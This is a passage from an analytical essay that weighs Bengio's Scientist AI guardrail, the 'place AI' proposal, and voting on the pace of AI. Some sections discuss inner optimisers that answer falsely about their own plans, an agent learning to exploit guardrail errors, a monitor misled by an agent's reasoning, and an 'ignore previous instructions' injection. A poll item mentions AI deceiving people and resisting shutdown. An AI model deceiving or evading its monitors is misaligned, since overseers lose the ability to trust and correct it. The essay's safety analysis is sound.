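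The case for a small *R<sub>shell</sub>* is that serious harm takes coordinated errors, with the guardrail missing the danger repeatedly in ways that all serve the same plan. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this to winning at Go by luck. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes a hundred good moves, a random player wins with probability 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. The 2026 paper describes a hypothetical case in which Q is the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms its users. Q would have to approve 100 harmful turns with each of 100 users, or 10,000 in total. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a fraction of only 10<sup>−20,000</sup> of predictors would make all 10,000.

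The researchers present that figure as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure is so small because the illustration does. A predictor with a single blind spot, such as treating growing dependence on a chatbot as harmless, could misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred had the blind spot, the share would be 0.01. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss barely changes.

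The case for a small *C<sub>bad</sub>* rests on consequence-invariance. If no training signal points toward dangerous predictors, training can favour them only by accident, when danger happens to correlate with something it does reward, such as a good fit to the data. The researchers suggest comparing networks with equal loss to see whether anything visible to the training process predicts which ones are dangerous. Such experiments can show that a factor is too large but cannot prove that it is small.

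| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds for any finite *C<sub>bad</sub>* | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Overconfident answers become rare as training continues | Proved, assuming that Q converges to the posterior |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued |
| Training does not greatly multiply them | Argued |
| Statements in the factual syntax keep their ordinary meaning | Argued, and open to testing |
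| The exact posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |

Bengio's public statements are bolder than this. In April he told 80,000 Hours that the remaining risk was "astronomically unlikely", and said that measures such as adding noise during training helped secure the guarantees. But the July paper leaves the effect of noise on *C<sub>bad</sub>* to future research. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but adds that the case rests on assumptions.

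Readers who doubt the argument about *C<sub>bad</sub>* can rely on a simpler result in the paper. With enough computation, Q approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, Q eventually will be too. But every real training run stops before Q converges, and this result doesn't rule out a dangerous predictor arising before then.

### What the bound leaves out

The theorem addresses only the danger that Q itself develops a hidden goal. It doesn't cover misuse by people, honest mistakes, agents built on top of Q, hostile queries, or interactions between several predictors. It also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data.

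The theorem excludes honest mistakes, and this exclusion is larger than it may seem, because the theorem measures harm by what the posterior predicts, not by what happens. Suppose that D damages the liver after five years and no study has followed patients for more than two. Based on the available evidence, Q gives liver damage a low probability, the guardrail releases the answer, and patients fall ill. Every condition of the theorem can still hold in this case. A predictor with no stake in the outcome can still be wrong about it, so the surgeon needs other ways to find out when it is.

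The design may offer some defence against hostile text. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the first stage records that somebody wrote them, so Q need not treat them as an instruction. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker might corrupt the training data or the recording program.

### The predictor as part of an agent

LawZero also wants companies to use Q to monitor their existing agents. Q would estimate the harm that each proposed action could do and block the most harmful ones. According to Bengio, an agent can outwit the small monitors that companies use now, and the large ones are themselves agents that nobody has reason to trust.

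Anthropic's monitor failed because it treated Mythos 5's written reasoning as true. A Scientist AI would record that reasoning as the agent's claim and separately estimate whether the surroundings were simulated. Separating the claim from its truth is the right response to that failure, but nobody has yet shown that a trained system would do it reliably.

LawZero's next step is an agent. Its scaffold would use Q to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal and to cause harm, then carry out the best one. Bengio admitted to 80,000 Hours that he could have explained this better, because his talks had focused on the predictor without goals. He now wants an agent "that has the same kind of safety guarantees".

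He would use a single network both to choose actions and to judge their harm. If engineers trained the two parts separately, the part that chooses actions could learn where the guardrail makes mistakes and exploit them. Training them together would keep it away from actions the guardrail is uncertain about. The July paper gives no proof for such an agent and leaves it to later work. LawZero's design therefore doesn't serve human-only action unless somebody forbids the second half of its programme, which is to build such agents.

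*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes a more direct way to reach the same outcome. If someone asks the system how to cure cancer, it might reply with a series of steps that includes building an agent to do it. The guardrail should withhold that reply if Q detects the danger. If Q doesn't detect it, a rule that only people act will not help, because people would carry out the steps.

### Learning causes without experiments

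The same post argues that a system which never acts cannot learn what causes what. If patients who take drug D have fewer strokes, the drug may prevent strokes, or doctors may prescribe it mainly to healthier patients. Observational data often fit both explanations equally well. An experimenter can find out which is true by giving the drug to patients chosen at random. The post concludes that a passive learner will understand less than an agent that explores, and will fall behind it.

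A commenter replied that a learner can start from general assumptions, for instance that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that a system that collects causal ideas from human writing is an index of knowledge, not a scientist.

Both overlook how much of the record comes from experiments that other people ran. The trial of D assigned patients at random, so its counts carry causal information even for a reader who has never treated a patient. Bengio makes a similar point about practical skills. Q could learn from logs of what any agent did and what followed, even if Q was not involved.

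Q could also help people choose the next experiment. Bengio separates making the best prediction from existing data from deciding which new data to collect, and a good predictor can estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty. At a probability of 0.70, the uncertainty about D is 0.88 bits. A trial that settled the question would remove all of it, while a survey of doctors' opinions might remove almost none. People would still have to run the trial. The objection is therefore a reason to think that human-only action slows science down to the extent that people run experiments more slowly than machines, but not that a passive learner can't learn about causes.

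### Goals and beliefs that stay hidden

Even if training never rewards consequences, the network might develop a process that pursues a goal, which researchers call an inner optimiser. Such a process could give honest answers about most things and false ones about its own plan. Bengio and colleagues reply that this deception would need a long series of coordinated errors on safety questions, that such patterns are rare at every level of loss, and that the loss penalises each error. This reply repeats the argument about *R<sub>shell</sub>* and *C<sub>bad</sub>*, so it will not persuade anyone who already doubted that argument. A sceptic can add that planning toward a goal may help a network explain difficult data. Training would then favour networks that plan, and *C<sub>bad</sub>* could be large without an accident.

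The network may also contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The statement "D halves strokes" should be about the drug, but the network might come to treat it as "leading cardiologists would agree that D halves strokes". The two readings give the same answer almost everywhere in the records, but they differ where the experts are wrong, which is where the surgeon most needs help.

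Asked in November 2025 which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning. The July paper argues that a statement has to fit its paraphrases, translations and contradictions as well as the measurements, and that a warped meaning would make all of these harder to explain together. It is reasonable to expect networks to avoid that added difficulty, and the paper proposes tests of this, such as asking about the same claim in both syntaxes and checking whether the answers differ when they should.

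Bengio doesn't claim to solve the whole problem. He said in the same talk that the system might know something and still report uncertainty, but that people could trust it when it was confident. The July paper defines overconfidence precisely. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, Q is overconfident if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90. Such answers become rare if Q converges to the posterior, though any single answer may still be overconfident. Few questions about harm have a certain answer, so the scaffold can instead ask whether the probability of harm lies between, say, 0.01 and 0.02, which has a definite answer given the prior and the data.

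Knowledge that the system does not disclose does little harm if the guardrail withholds uncertain answers, although the surgeon then gets fewer answers. Beliefs that no sentence can express are more troubling, because neither the explainer nor a question in English can reveal them. Bengio and colleagues concede this, but again reply that a hidden belief becomes dangerous only through coordinated errors in the answers.

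### Whether it can arrive in time

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics also object that Scientist AI may come too late to matter, because the leading companies are advancing so fast and are so expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026 and expected hundreds of millions from governments. Bengio thinks a full-scale model would cost billions.

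Bengio argues that the method itself need not cost more than the current one. It can use the same networks, the same raw text and most of the same techniques, with a different loss and a different way of presenting the data. He also expects a more capable system, because models that learn causes cope better when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably have invested in a method that made their models better. Bengio answered that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they have, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

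The mathematical guarantee applies only to a model trained from scratch. LawZero therefore plans two cheaper demonstrations. In one, it would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would take a large existing model and continue its training with the new loss and the reformatted data. Bengio hopes that deception will fall steadily during this training without a loss of ability. This second version is the one most likely to be ready soon, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. Bengio accepts this, but thinks the result would "probably" be fine, especially for a guardrail.

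Early work has shown that ability will be hard to measure. Bengio said that most open models his team tried lost points on standard tests after a little further training of any kind, probably because their makers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A converted model's score could therefore drop for this reason, and not because honesty made it less capable.

In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development. No results from either demonstration had come to light by early December, and the July paper reports no experiments. Bengio answers the charge of lateness by arguing that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches at once. That is a good reason to fund the experiments, but it doesn't show whether they will succeed.

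## Place AI: a fixed model that people explore

LawZero wants to change how engineers train a model, while a forum writer called ank would leave the trained model unchanged and change how people access it. Once training ends, a language model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. In 2025 ank proposed "place AI", which would open that file to the public as a space, like a video game world, where people walk around and only they act.

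The proposal has attracted little discussion beyond a few threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people debate AI risk. It combines letting people explore a model's possible outputs directly, which programmers could try now, with a vision of simulated worlds that nobody knows how to build.

### The library and the librarian

*Places of Loving Grace*, a collection of ank's posts and the replies to them, compares a chatbot to a librarian who reads out short quotations but lets nobody into the library. It compares an agent to a worse librarian, who has stopped quoting and goes into people's homes to take and change things. The library consists of humanity's own writing, which ank thinks the AI companies stole, so ank considers it unfair that people can't go in.

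The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a language model doesn't store the books. It keeps statistical patterns and some memorised passages, so a surgeon who walked in would not find the trial report on drug D on a shelf. A commenter called daijin made the related point that collections of source texts help prevent AI from inventing facts, which human authors don't usually do, and that "wrapping some fake grass around it is not the solution". ank replied that the purpose was safety.

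ank uses a rubbish heap to illustrate what a visitor would do inside the model. Someone throws out the duplicates, gives each remaining item its own square, moves related items close together and draws arrows between them. A player then stands next to a monkey, which serves as the prompt. The nearest item is a pair of chewing lips. When the player steps over to it, the prompt becomes "monkey chews". The nearest item is now a banana, with an apple a little farther off and an old tyre in the distance, because monkeys rarely chew tyres.

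This is close to how a language model produces text. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes how this usually works. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In ank's version, the player's choice replaces the random draw, and distance represents probability.

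Unlike the items in the heap, the words move. The model's file is fixed, but a computer has to recalculate every probability from the whole text each time the player moves, so "tyre" might be far from "monkey chews" but quite near to "the monkey in the garage chews".

### The middleman and the shady builder

In *Share AI Safety Ideas*, a thread that invited unconventional safety proposals, ank (2025) argues against AI agents, calling any agent "just a middleman, a shady builder". ank thinks that a good agent would sooner or later build the worlds people want to live in, but would work too fast and listen too little. It would also make mistakes, since only someone who knew every possible future could avoid them. People could build the same worlds themselves, at their own pace, and vote on the rules, so ank considers the agent a dangerous and unnecessary step.

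ank aimed the phrase at agents and thought that a static place escapes it. A place has no plans, and it changes only when people change it. But somebody has to turn the file into a place, and that person makes many of the choices that a builder makes. ank even predicts that the next Steve Jobs or Bill Gates will be whoever converts a language model into a world that ordinary people can understand. Such a company would decide what visitors see first, how far they can see and what the signs say.

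Writing the signs alone takes a lot of judgement. Max Tegmark shared a finding that one model arranges numbers in a spiral, with 11, 21 and 31 directly above 1, and ank suggests displaying it as a spiral staircase. Anyone can check the labels on that staircase by counting. It would be much harder to label the part of a model that responds to trustworthy hospitals, because a researcher would first have to establish whether it responds to good surgery, fame or confident advertising. A three-dimensional map also has to leave out most of the relationships in a model with thousands of dimensions, and its designer chooses which ones to keep.

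The complaint about shady builders also applies to places, because the builder of a place is still an intermediary. It applies less strongly because that builder is a human organisation that customers can question and courts can fine, and it may work slowly.

### What a fixed file secures

A file that nobody runs can't look for money, copy itself or resist deletion. It also stays the same between visits, which makes it easier to check. If a patient types "the best hospital for a new heart valve is" and one name appears much nearer than the others, an auditor can enter the same words next month and get the same probabilities. The auditor can then change one word at a time to see which words bring that hospital nearer.

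However, the models behind today's agents are normally fixed files too. Anyone who has the file can write a scaffold that turns the model into an agent. Moving from word to word does not require a human either. A player who always steps to the nearest item produces exactly the text that a chatbot would write if it were set to always choose the likeliest token, and a few lines of code can take the same steps. *Places of Loving Grace* describes static AI as safe by definition but adds in brackets that people can make it unsafe. That remark gives critics most of what they need, because the safety depends on what people refrain from doing with the file.

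Keeping a model fixed doesn't remove a bias that training put there. If training on human approval taught the model to favour flattering words, visitors would find those words easier to reach at every step, even though they took every step themselves.

ank wants to stop people from turning models into agents by law, and through lists of permitted models built into graphics chips. The proposal isn't a strict rule that only people act. It would ban agents that run for longer than a few minutes, and elsewhere ank accepts agents that a person starts and supervises for less than an hour.

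ank introduced the chip lists as the only complete solution that could make AI "100% safe". A commenter called Buck objected that anyone could get round a list of forbidden models by adding a little noise to a model's weights. ank switched to a list of permitted models and a softer claim, that people could be "50% sure we'll have 99% security in most cases". Another commenter, Winston, preferred the softer claim but called the change a bait and switch. ank's answer to Winston described a version of the plan, with place AI in it, as 100 per cent safe once more. The exchange concerned the chips, but place AI depends on them or on something else that keeps people from running the file as they like.

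### The Multiversal Typewriter

ank's most practical suggestion is a writing program called the "Multiversal Typewriter". As the writer types, it shows the possible next words as three-dimensional objects with captions, such as a monkey eating for the word "eats". It would display hundreds or thousands of them and look several steps ahead. ank expects the results to be better than what chatbots and people write together now, and promises that the text "will finally truly be yours".

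A thousand options at each step make a million two-word continuations and a billion three-word ones. No one could look through that many, so the program has to leave out nearly all of them. If it offers three words at each step, a writer can build 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, different ten-word sentences.

| Words on offer at each step | Possible ten-word texts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59,049 |
| 10 | 10 billion |
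| 100 | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| A whole vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10<sup>47</sup> |

Most of the 10<sup>47</sup> texts in the bottom row are gibberish, so that row exaggerates what the writer loses. A fairer comparison might assume that 100 words would make sense at each step. Even then, the typewriter can produce only about one in 1.7 quadrillion of the sensible texts, and the model has selected all of those in advance. If the patient is writing to complain about her hospital and the program offers only "writing", "pleased" and "grateful" after "I am", she can write thousands of polite sentences but cannot write that she is furious.

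She can still type "furious" herself, because ank's program lets writers type freely as well as choose from a menu. So how much the preselection matters depends on whether writers still use their own words when they see suggestions.

Reynolds and McDonell had already built something similar. Over several months they tested a tool that used the language model GPT-3 to expand a story into a branching tree, which writers could view whole or read one branch at a time as ordinary text. Their five testers wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it, and three reported a creative freedom they hadn't imagined before. But when the tool made generating text easier than editing or rearranging it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model produced. In response, the researchers developed easier ways to edit text, move it and merge branches.

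They also had to decide where the story should branch. At some points the model gives its top token a probability above 99 per cent, and forcing a branch there produces nonsense. One method they describe draws different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. If "banana" has a probability of 0.60, "apple" 0.25 and "leaf" 0.12, a threshold of 0.95 will usually show all three and stop before reaching "tyre". This rule is sensible for a readable story, but whoever sets the threshold determines how often a writer sees an unusual idea.

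More recent evidence casts doubt on the promise that the text will be the writer's own. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant based on GPT-3, which had been instructed to take one side, suggested how the text might continue. The researchers interviewed 19 writers while replaying each writer's session, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions.

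Reading and judging suggestions took up much of the time writers would otherwise have spent finding ideas and words. They often looked at a suggestion before working out what they thought, then elaborated on it. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text the writers had accepted directly. The writers didn't notice this influence, and they felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

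Bhat and colleagues chose a biased assistant to make the process easier to see, and it showed a suggested continuation at the cursor rather than a range of alternatives. A writer who sees 50 possible words, some of which contradict each other, may be harder to lead in one direction, though the study didn't test this. It did show that a writer's sense of control is poor evidence that the ideas are her own, which gives designers a reason to hold suggestions back until the writer asks for them.

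An explorable display can also show alternatives that a chatbot's single reply leaves out. A chatbot might name one hospital even though the model gave another almost the same probability. A patient who saw both would know to look further, but she would also need to remember that these probabilities, however they are displayed, describe what people tend to write about hospitals.

### Whether a static model can take instructions

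The commenter WillPearson doubted that static models would be much use day to day, because people can't instruct them to behave differently. In reply, ank compared an agent to a spider and the static place to its web, and said that nobody needs the spider if they already have all the webs. People could enlarge the model through further training, edit it as players remodel a house in the game *The Sims*, or hide the parts they don't want.

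The objection is too strong. A chatbot can follow instructions while its weights stay fixed, because the instruction is part of the text it starts from. In ank's terms, a visitor who types "explain this operation to a child" has walked to a different part of the place. She then has to choose the explanation word by word, which is slow, or let a program choose for her, which brings back the librarian. Lasting changes are harder, because few people can edit a file of billions of numbers and predict the result, and each edit or round of training produces a new file that somebody has to check.

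WillPearson also thought such models might make good scientists, since they could be detached from human needs. LawZero has a similar hope for its predictor, though it relies on a special form of training to achieve this.

### The simulated multiverse

Besides the typewriter, ank imagines a digital copy of the Earth that people enter through a screen, a headset or eventually a wireless connection to the brain. Someone could sit in an armchair, close their eyes and make coffee in a simulated copy of their own kitchen. Injuries there couldn't kill them. Other versions of the Earth would allow magic, or let everybody own an Eiffel Tower. In the final stage, people would move among all possible worlds and see every consequence of a choice before making it. ank thought the armchair might take only a year or two to build if people concentrated on it.

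None of this follows from a trained model being a fixed file. A language model contains patterns from what people have already written, not a record of future events. To show the patient every consequence of choosing one hospital, a simulation would need unrecorded facts about her body, her surgeon and the other patients, and would have to calculate what follows from them. A display presented as showing every consequence would be showing predictions, and visitors might trust those predictions more because they could walk around inside the display.

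WillPearson raised a version of this problem, arguing that threats like gamma-ray bursts and aliens come from outside what the simulation models. It could represent them only as probabilities, and the number of branches would grow enormously. WillPearson also asked how democracy would work among people who had forgotten that the real world exists. ank replied that forgetting should be an informed choice, limited at first to an hour or two so that people remember to eat. In response to the point about threats, ank agreed that the physical world comes first and said that place AI is "just one of the ways" and people shouldn't rely on it alone.

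## Letting voters set the pace of change

A rule that only people may act doesn't settle which people should act or how fast. The heart patient chose her own hospital, but executives and officials she never met decided to let AI advise patients and when to start. Such decisions matter more as the advice improves. If AI could design a hundred promising drugs, crops and weapons a week, someone would have to decide how many of those designs people act on.

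ank wants everyone to decide together, so that people build the future "at our own pace and on our own terms". By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei's plan would let a government agency block a training run, whereas a rival essay by OpenAI's leaders names no government role.

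### The change button

ank proposes an "AI Election Day" at least once a year, when everybody votes on how AI should change. People would also use the day to check that they can still switch AI off and live without it. Every AI would have a "change button", and if half the voters wanted something changed, engineers would reconfigure it. Agents would face a harder test: a mathematical proof of safety and the approval of at least half of humanity.

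In *Give Neo a Chance*, ank suggests having experts help inform these votes and splitting large political programmes into short, specific proposals. ank thinks 80 to 99 per cent of people could agree on many of these, for example that human life is important or that AI agents need some limits. That may be true of those two, but deciding which limits is harder, and ank has no evidence that as many people would agree on that.

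Separate votes can also produce a package that no voter fully supports. If ten proposals each win 90 per cent of the vote, a different tenth of the voters may have opposed each one, so that nobody supports all ten. If each proposal wins 99 per cent, at least 90 per cent of voters support all ten.

Somebody also has to turn the votes into a changed model. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this on a small scale in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. Researchers merged the duplicates, reworded the popular statements as principles and trained a model on them. The model did as well as a standard one on language and mathematics tests and showed less social bias. Anthropic didn't have to follow the votes, but it later used one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with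 disabilities, in a model it released. If the votes were binding, whoever merged and reworded the proposals would have a good deal of power.

### How Pol.is finds agreement

The Americans in that experiment voted on the website Pol.is, which ank also has in mind, but with a simpler display. Participants write statements of under 140 characters, which the site sends semi-randomly to other participants (Lavi, 2025, *One Person, One Bot*). Each reader clicks agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, so a person who dislikes it can only vote against it or write a different one.

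The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the rows differ most, and uses those directions to place everyone on a flat map. People who voted alike end up close together. A clustering program divides the map into a few groups using only the votes, not age or party.

To find statements that opposed groups share, Pol.is takes the proportion of each group that agreed and multiplies the proportions together. (It also makes a small correction for statements with few votes.) Suppose 1,000 people discuss AI in hospitals and fall into two groups:

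| Statement | Group A (800 people) | Group B (200 people) | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents should book operations | 95% agree | 10% agree | 78% | 0.095 |
| A doctor should be able to cancel any booking an AI makes | 75% agree | 75% agree | 75% | 0.56 |

An ordinary vote would rank the first statement higher, but Pol.is ranks the second higher because it has support in both groups. This gives a small group as much weight as a large one. The second statement doesn't settle the groups' disagreement over whether AI should book operations at all. Pol.is is good at finding a place to start negotiating, but somebody still has to decide the disputed questions.

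### Taiwan and Uber

In 2015 Taiwan's government and civic-minded programmers used Pol.is to discuss how to regulate Uber, the ride-hailing company. The online stage lasted about a month, and officials, Uber and taxi associations then discussed the points of agreement in a live-streamed meeting. Participants began in camps for and against Uber. By the end, about 95 per cent agreed that the government should use the occasion to push the taxi industry to match Uber's quality of service.

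The next year the government created a new class of taxi that could take bookings through apps. Uber did not comply at first. It suspended its service in February 2017, after Taiwan sharply raised fines for unlicensed transport, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental firms. The consultation helped shape a rule, but the government needed fines to enforce it.

By 2018 the organisers had used the same process, called vTaiwan, on 26 issues, and they reported government action on more than 80 per cent of them. That is a good record, although the organisers compiled it themselves and officials were free to ignore any result. At most a few thousand of Taiwan's about 23 million people discussed Uber, and all of them had chosen to take part. It is encouraging that volunteers can find common ground on taxis, but this is limited evidence about how a binding vote by half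 of humanity would work.

### Public consent to advanced AI

The wider case for asking the public is that everyone bears the risks of advanced AI, including people who never use it. Reisman (2025), in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*, argues that a democratic decision gets its legitimacy from how people reach it. On this view, a wise plan from an AI or a company would still need the public's consent.

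The best-known demand for consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day.

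The statement doesn't define buy-in. A government could measure it by referendum, by an act of parliament or by opinion poll, and might get three different answers. The prohibition depends on a system's capability, not on whether it acts, so it would cover a superintelligent oracle as well as an agent.

Polls show wide support for going slower. In the institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The pollsters classed 64 per cent as wanting superhuman AI either never developed or developed only after confirmation that people can control it. Another 16 per cent were ambivalent, and 16 per cent were content with ordinary commercial development or wanted it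 as fast as possible. Max Tegmark therefore went too far in concluding that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence.

Other pollsters got similar results. Two-thirds of the 1,509 adults in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* favoured a pause until stronger regulations were in place, and 16 per cent opposed it. A year later, Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults held that view, including 54 per cent of Republicans, while 8 per cent thought development too slow. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, its September 2026 poll showed that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. However, respondents gave up nothing by favouring a slowdown, and few of these questions mentioned its possible drawbacks.

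Voters faced real consequences on 3 November 2026, when American towns and counties voted on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local contests. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs voters' approval if it covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or takes more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.

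This is close to what ank wants, since citizens decide what gets built near them before construction starts. But Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters were concerned about electricity costs and local control as well as the speed of AI building. A town can refuse a data centre because of its water use and have no opinion on whether AI should act for people. Ballot measures on data centres also tend to appear where opposition is already strong, and a company can still build in the next county.

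### Switzerland's five-year pause

Switzerland has held a national vote on the pace of a technology. Its citizens can force a vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, and the amendment passes if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of cantons (states). Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops used this procedure to propose a five-year moratorium on growing them commercially. The government and parliament advised voters to reject it. On 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent voted yes, with a majority in every canton. Turnout was about 42 per cent, so fewer than one eligible voter in four voted for the moratorium. A threshold of "half the voters" would mean very different things depending on whether it counted the people who stayed at home.

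The moratorium still allowed research and imports. While it was in force, the government funded a 12-million-franc research programme, which concluded in 2012 that GM plants posed no special risk to health or the environment. Parliament had already extended the moratorium in 2010, and it did so again that December and in 2017, 2021 and 2025. The moratorium was originally set for five years but now runs to the end of 2030, when it will have lasted 25. Parliament made every extension without a second popular vote.

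Critics of pauses can fairly say that this one lasted longer than the uncertainty that justified it. Its supporters can answer that the Swiss had other reasons, such as keeping GM and conventional crops apart on small farms, and that shoppers showed little interest in buying GM food. Both sides could learn from the 2005 amendment, which had an end date but did not say what evidence would justify letting it lapse, so there was no agreement on how the research findings should affect that decision. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting its prohibition but no date by which anyone must check whether they have been met.

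### Expertise and speed

Few voters can judge whether a training method is safe. ank replies that experts should inform the vote. Voters do often set an aim and leave the technical work to others, and the Americans in Bryson Gillette's poll seem to prefer this. Asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, they put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of technology companies. A large majority for slowing down therefore doesn't mean that most people want to run AI by referendum.

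The same poll suggests that informed voters would be no more reckless. Among people who scored high on its test of what AI can already do, 79 per cent saw possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48 per cent of low scorers. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had heard the worrying news were bound to score better. Self-described experts, by contrast, were more likely than low scorers to support unrestricted development, by 46 per cent to 39 per cent.

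A citizens' assembly is another way to combine public judgement with knowledge. It brings together a random sample of the public to hear experts and make recommendations. Belgium convened 60 residents to discuss AI over three weekends in 2024. Members learn far more than ordinary voters do, but everybody else has to trust them.

Votes are also slow. The Swiss campaigners handed in their signatures in 2003 and waited more than two years for their vote, while OpenAI offered its personal agents worldwide on a cheaper subscription about two months after launching them. At an annual AI Election Day, voters would often be judging models that companies had already replaced.

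Consultations can be fast. In March 2024 Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers about online fraud, much of which used AI-generated images of famous people, and about 450 people joined a one-day online assembly. Most participants wanted platforms to verify their advertisers, and in July Taiwan passed a law requiring it.

A slow vote matters less if nothing happens until voters approve. A company benefits from every delay if it may proceed until a majority stops it, but it has a reason to help the vote along if it needs permission first. Grove City's measure and the Statement on Superintelligence both take the permission-first approach. Requiring permission also delays useful things. Patients would wait longer for better heart valves if voters first had to approve the AI system that finds them.

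### Other countries and minorities

Swiss voters could keep GM crops out of Swiss fields whatever farmers did in Brazil, but they could not have kept out the effects of a superintelligence built abroad. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump resists slowing AI for fear of giving China an advantage. If that fear is justified, a national vote to slow AI could leave the voters with the same risks and less influence over them.

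Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that one country can't solve the problem alone. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. But Lifland wants America to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. A national vote could make America's offer more credible, since a president with a public mandate can less easily abandon it. It could also constrain negotiators if voters refused the compromises that a treaty needs. The vote by all of humanity that ank proposes avoids the problem only if every government holds an honest election and obeys the result.

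Within a country, a majority can impose its pace on people with more at stake. Healthy voters might choose a long pause that some sick people would not survive, or a fast programme that puts a mining town out of work. Pol.is gives each cluster of opinion a strong influence on which statements rank highest, but a minority of 2 per cent may never form a cluster. Lavi points to an older remedy, a constitution that ordinary majorities cannot easily change. Switzerland's requirement for a majority of cantons is weaker because it protects only minorities concentrated in one region, not patients scattered across the country.

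### When AI helps people vote

Voters may learn about AI from the systems they are judging. Labow found that before the 2026 elections, 21 per cent of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. Chatbots can shift political opinions in experiments, and a company has an obvious interest in how its chatbot answers questions about a vote on its own product. Reisman proposes giving people personal AI tools that have a duty of loyalty to their users and work with any company's systems. These tools would help against a biased owner, but less against a mistake or bias shared by the few underlying models.

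AI can also write the proposal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes citizens' assemblies as slow, expensive and limited to a few dozen people, and presents AI mediation as a first way past that limit. Its examples are Pol.is and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. DeepMind's researchers tested the machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in 2024. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a policy question. One model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The program chose the draft with the best predicted rankings, then revised it using the members' criticisms.

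Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The revised statements also gave weight to dissenting criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. This is a modest advantage over human mediators, but one program can serve thousands of groups at once. The machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The machine is compatible with human-only action because it writes text that people accept or reject. But people can take up a machine's ideas while feeling fully in control, as the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study showed. Members of a group also see only the drafts that the program selects.

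Lavi would go much further and give every citizen an AI delegate. The delegate would learn its owner's opinions and values, read every bill and vote on it. The owner could decide how much freedom to allow it and step in on any issue. Lavi's reason is that nobody has time to study every law, which is why people now hand the job to politicians for several years at a time.

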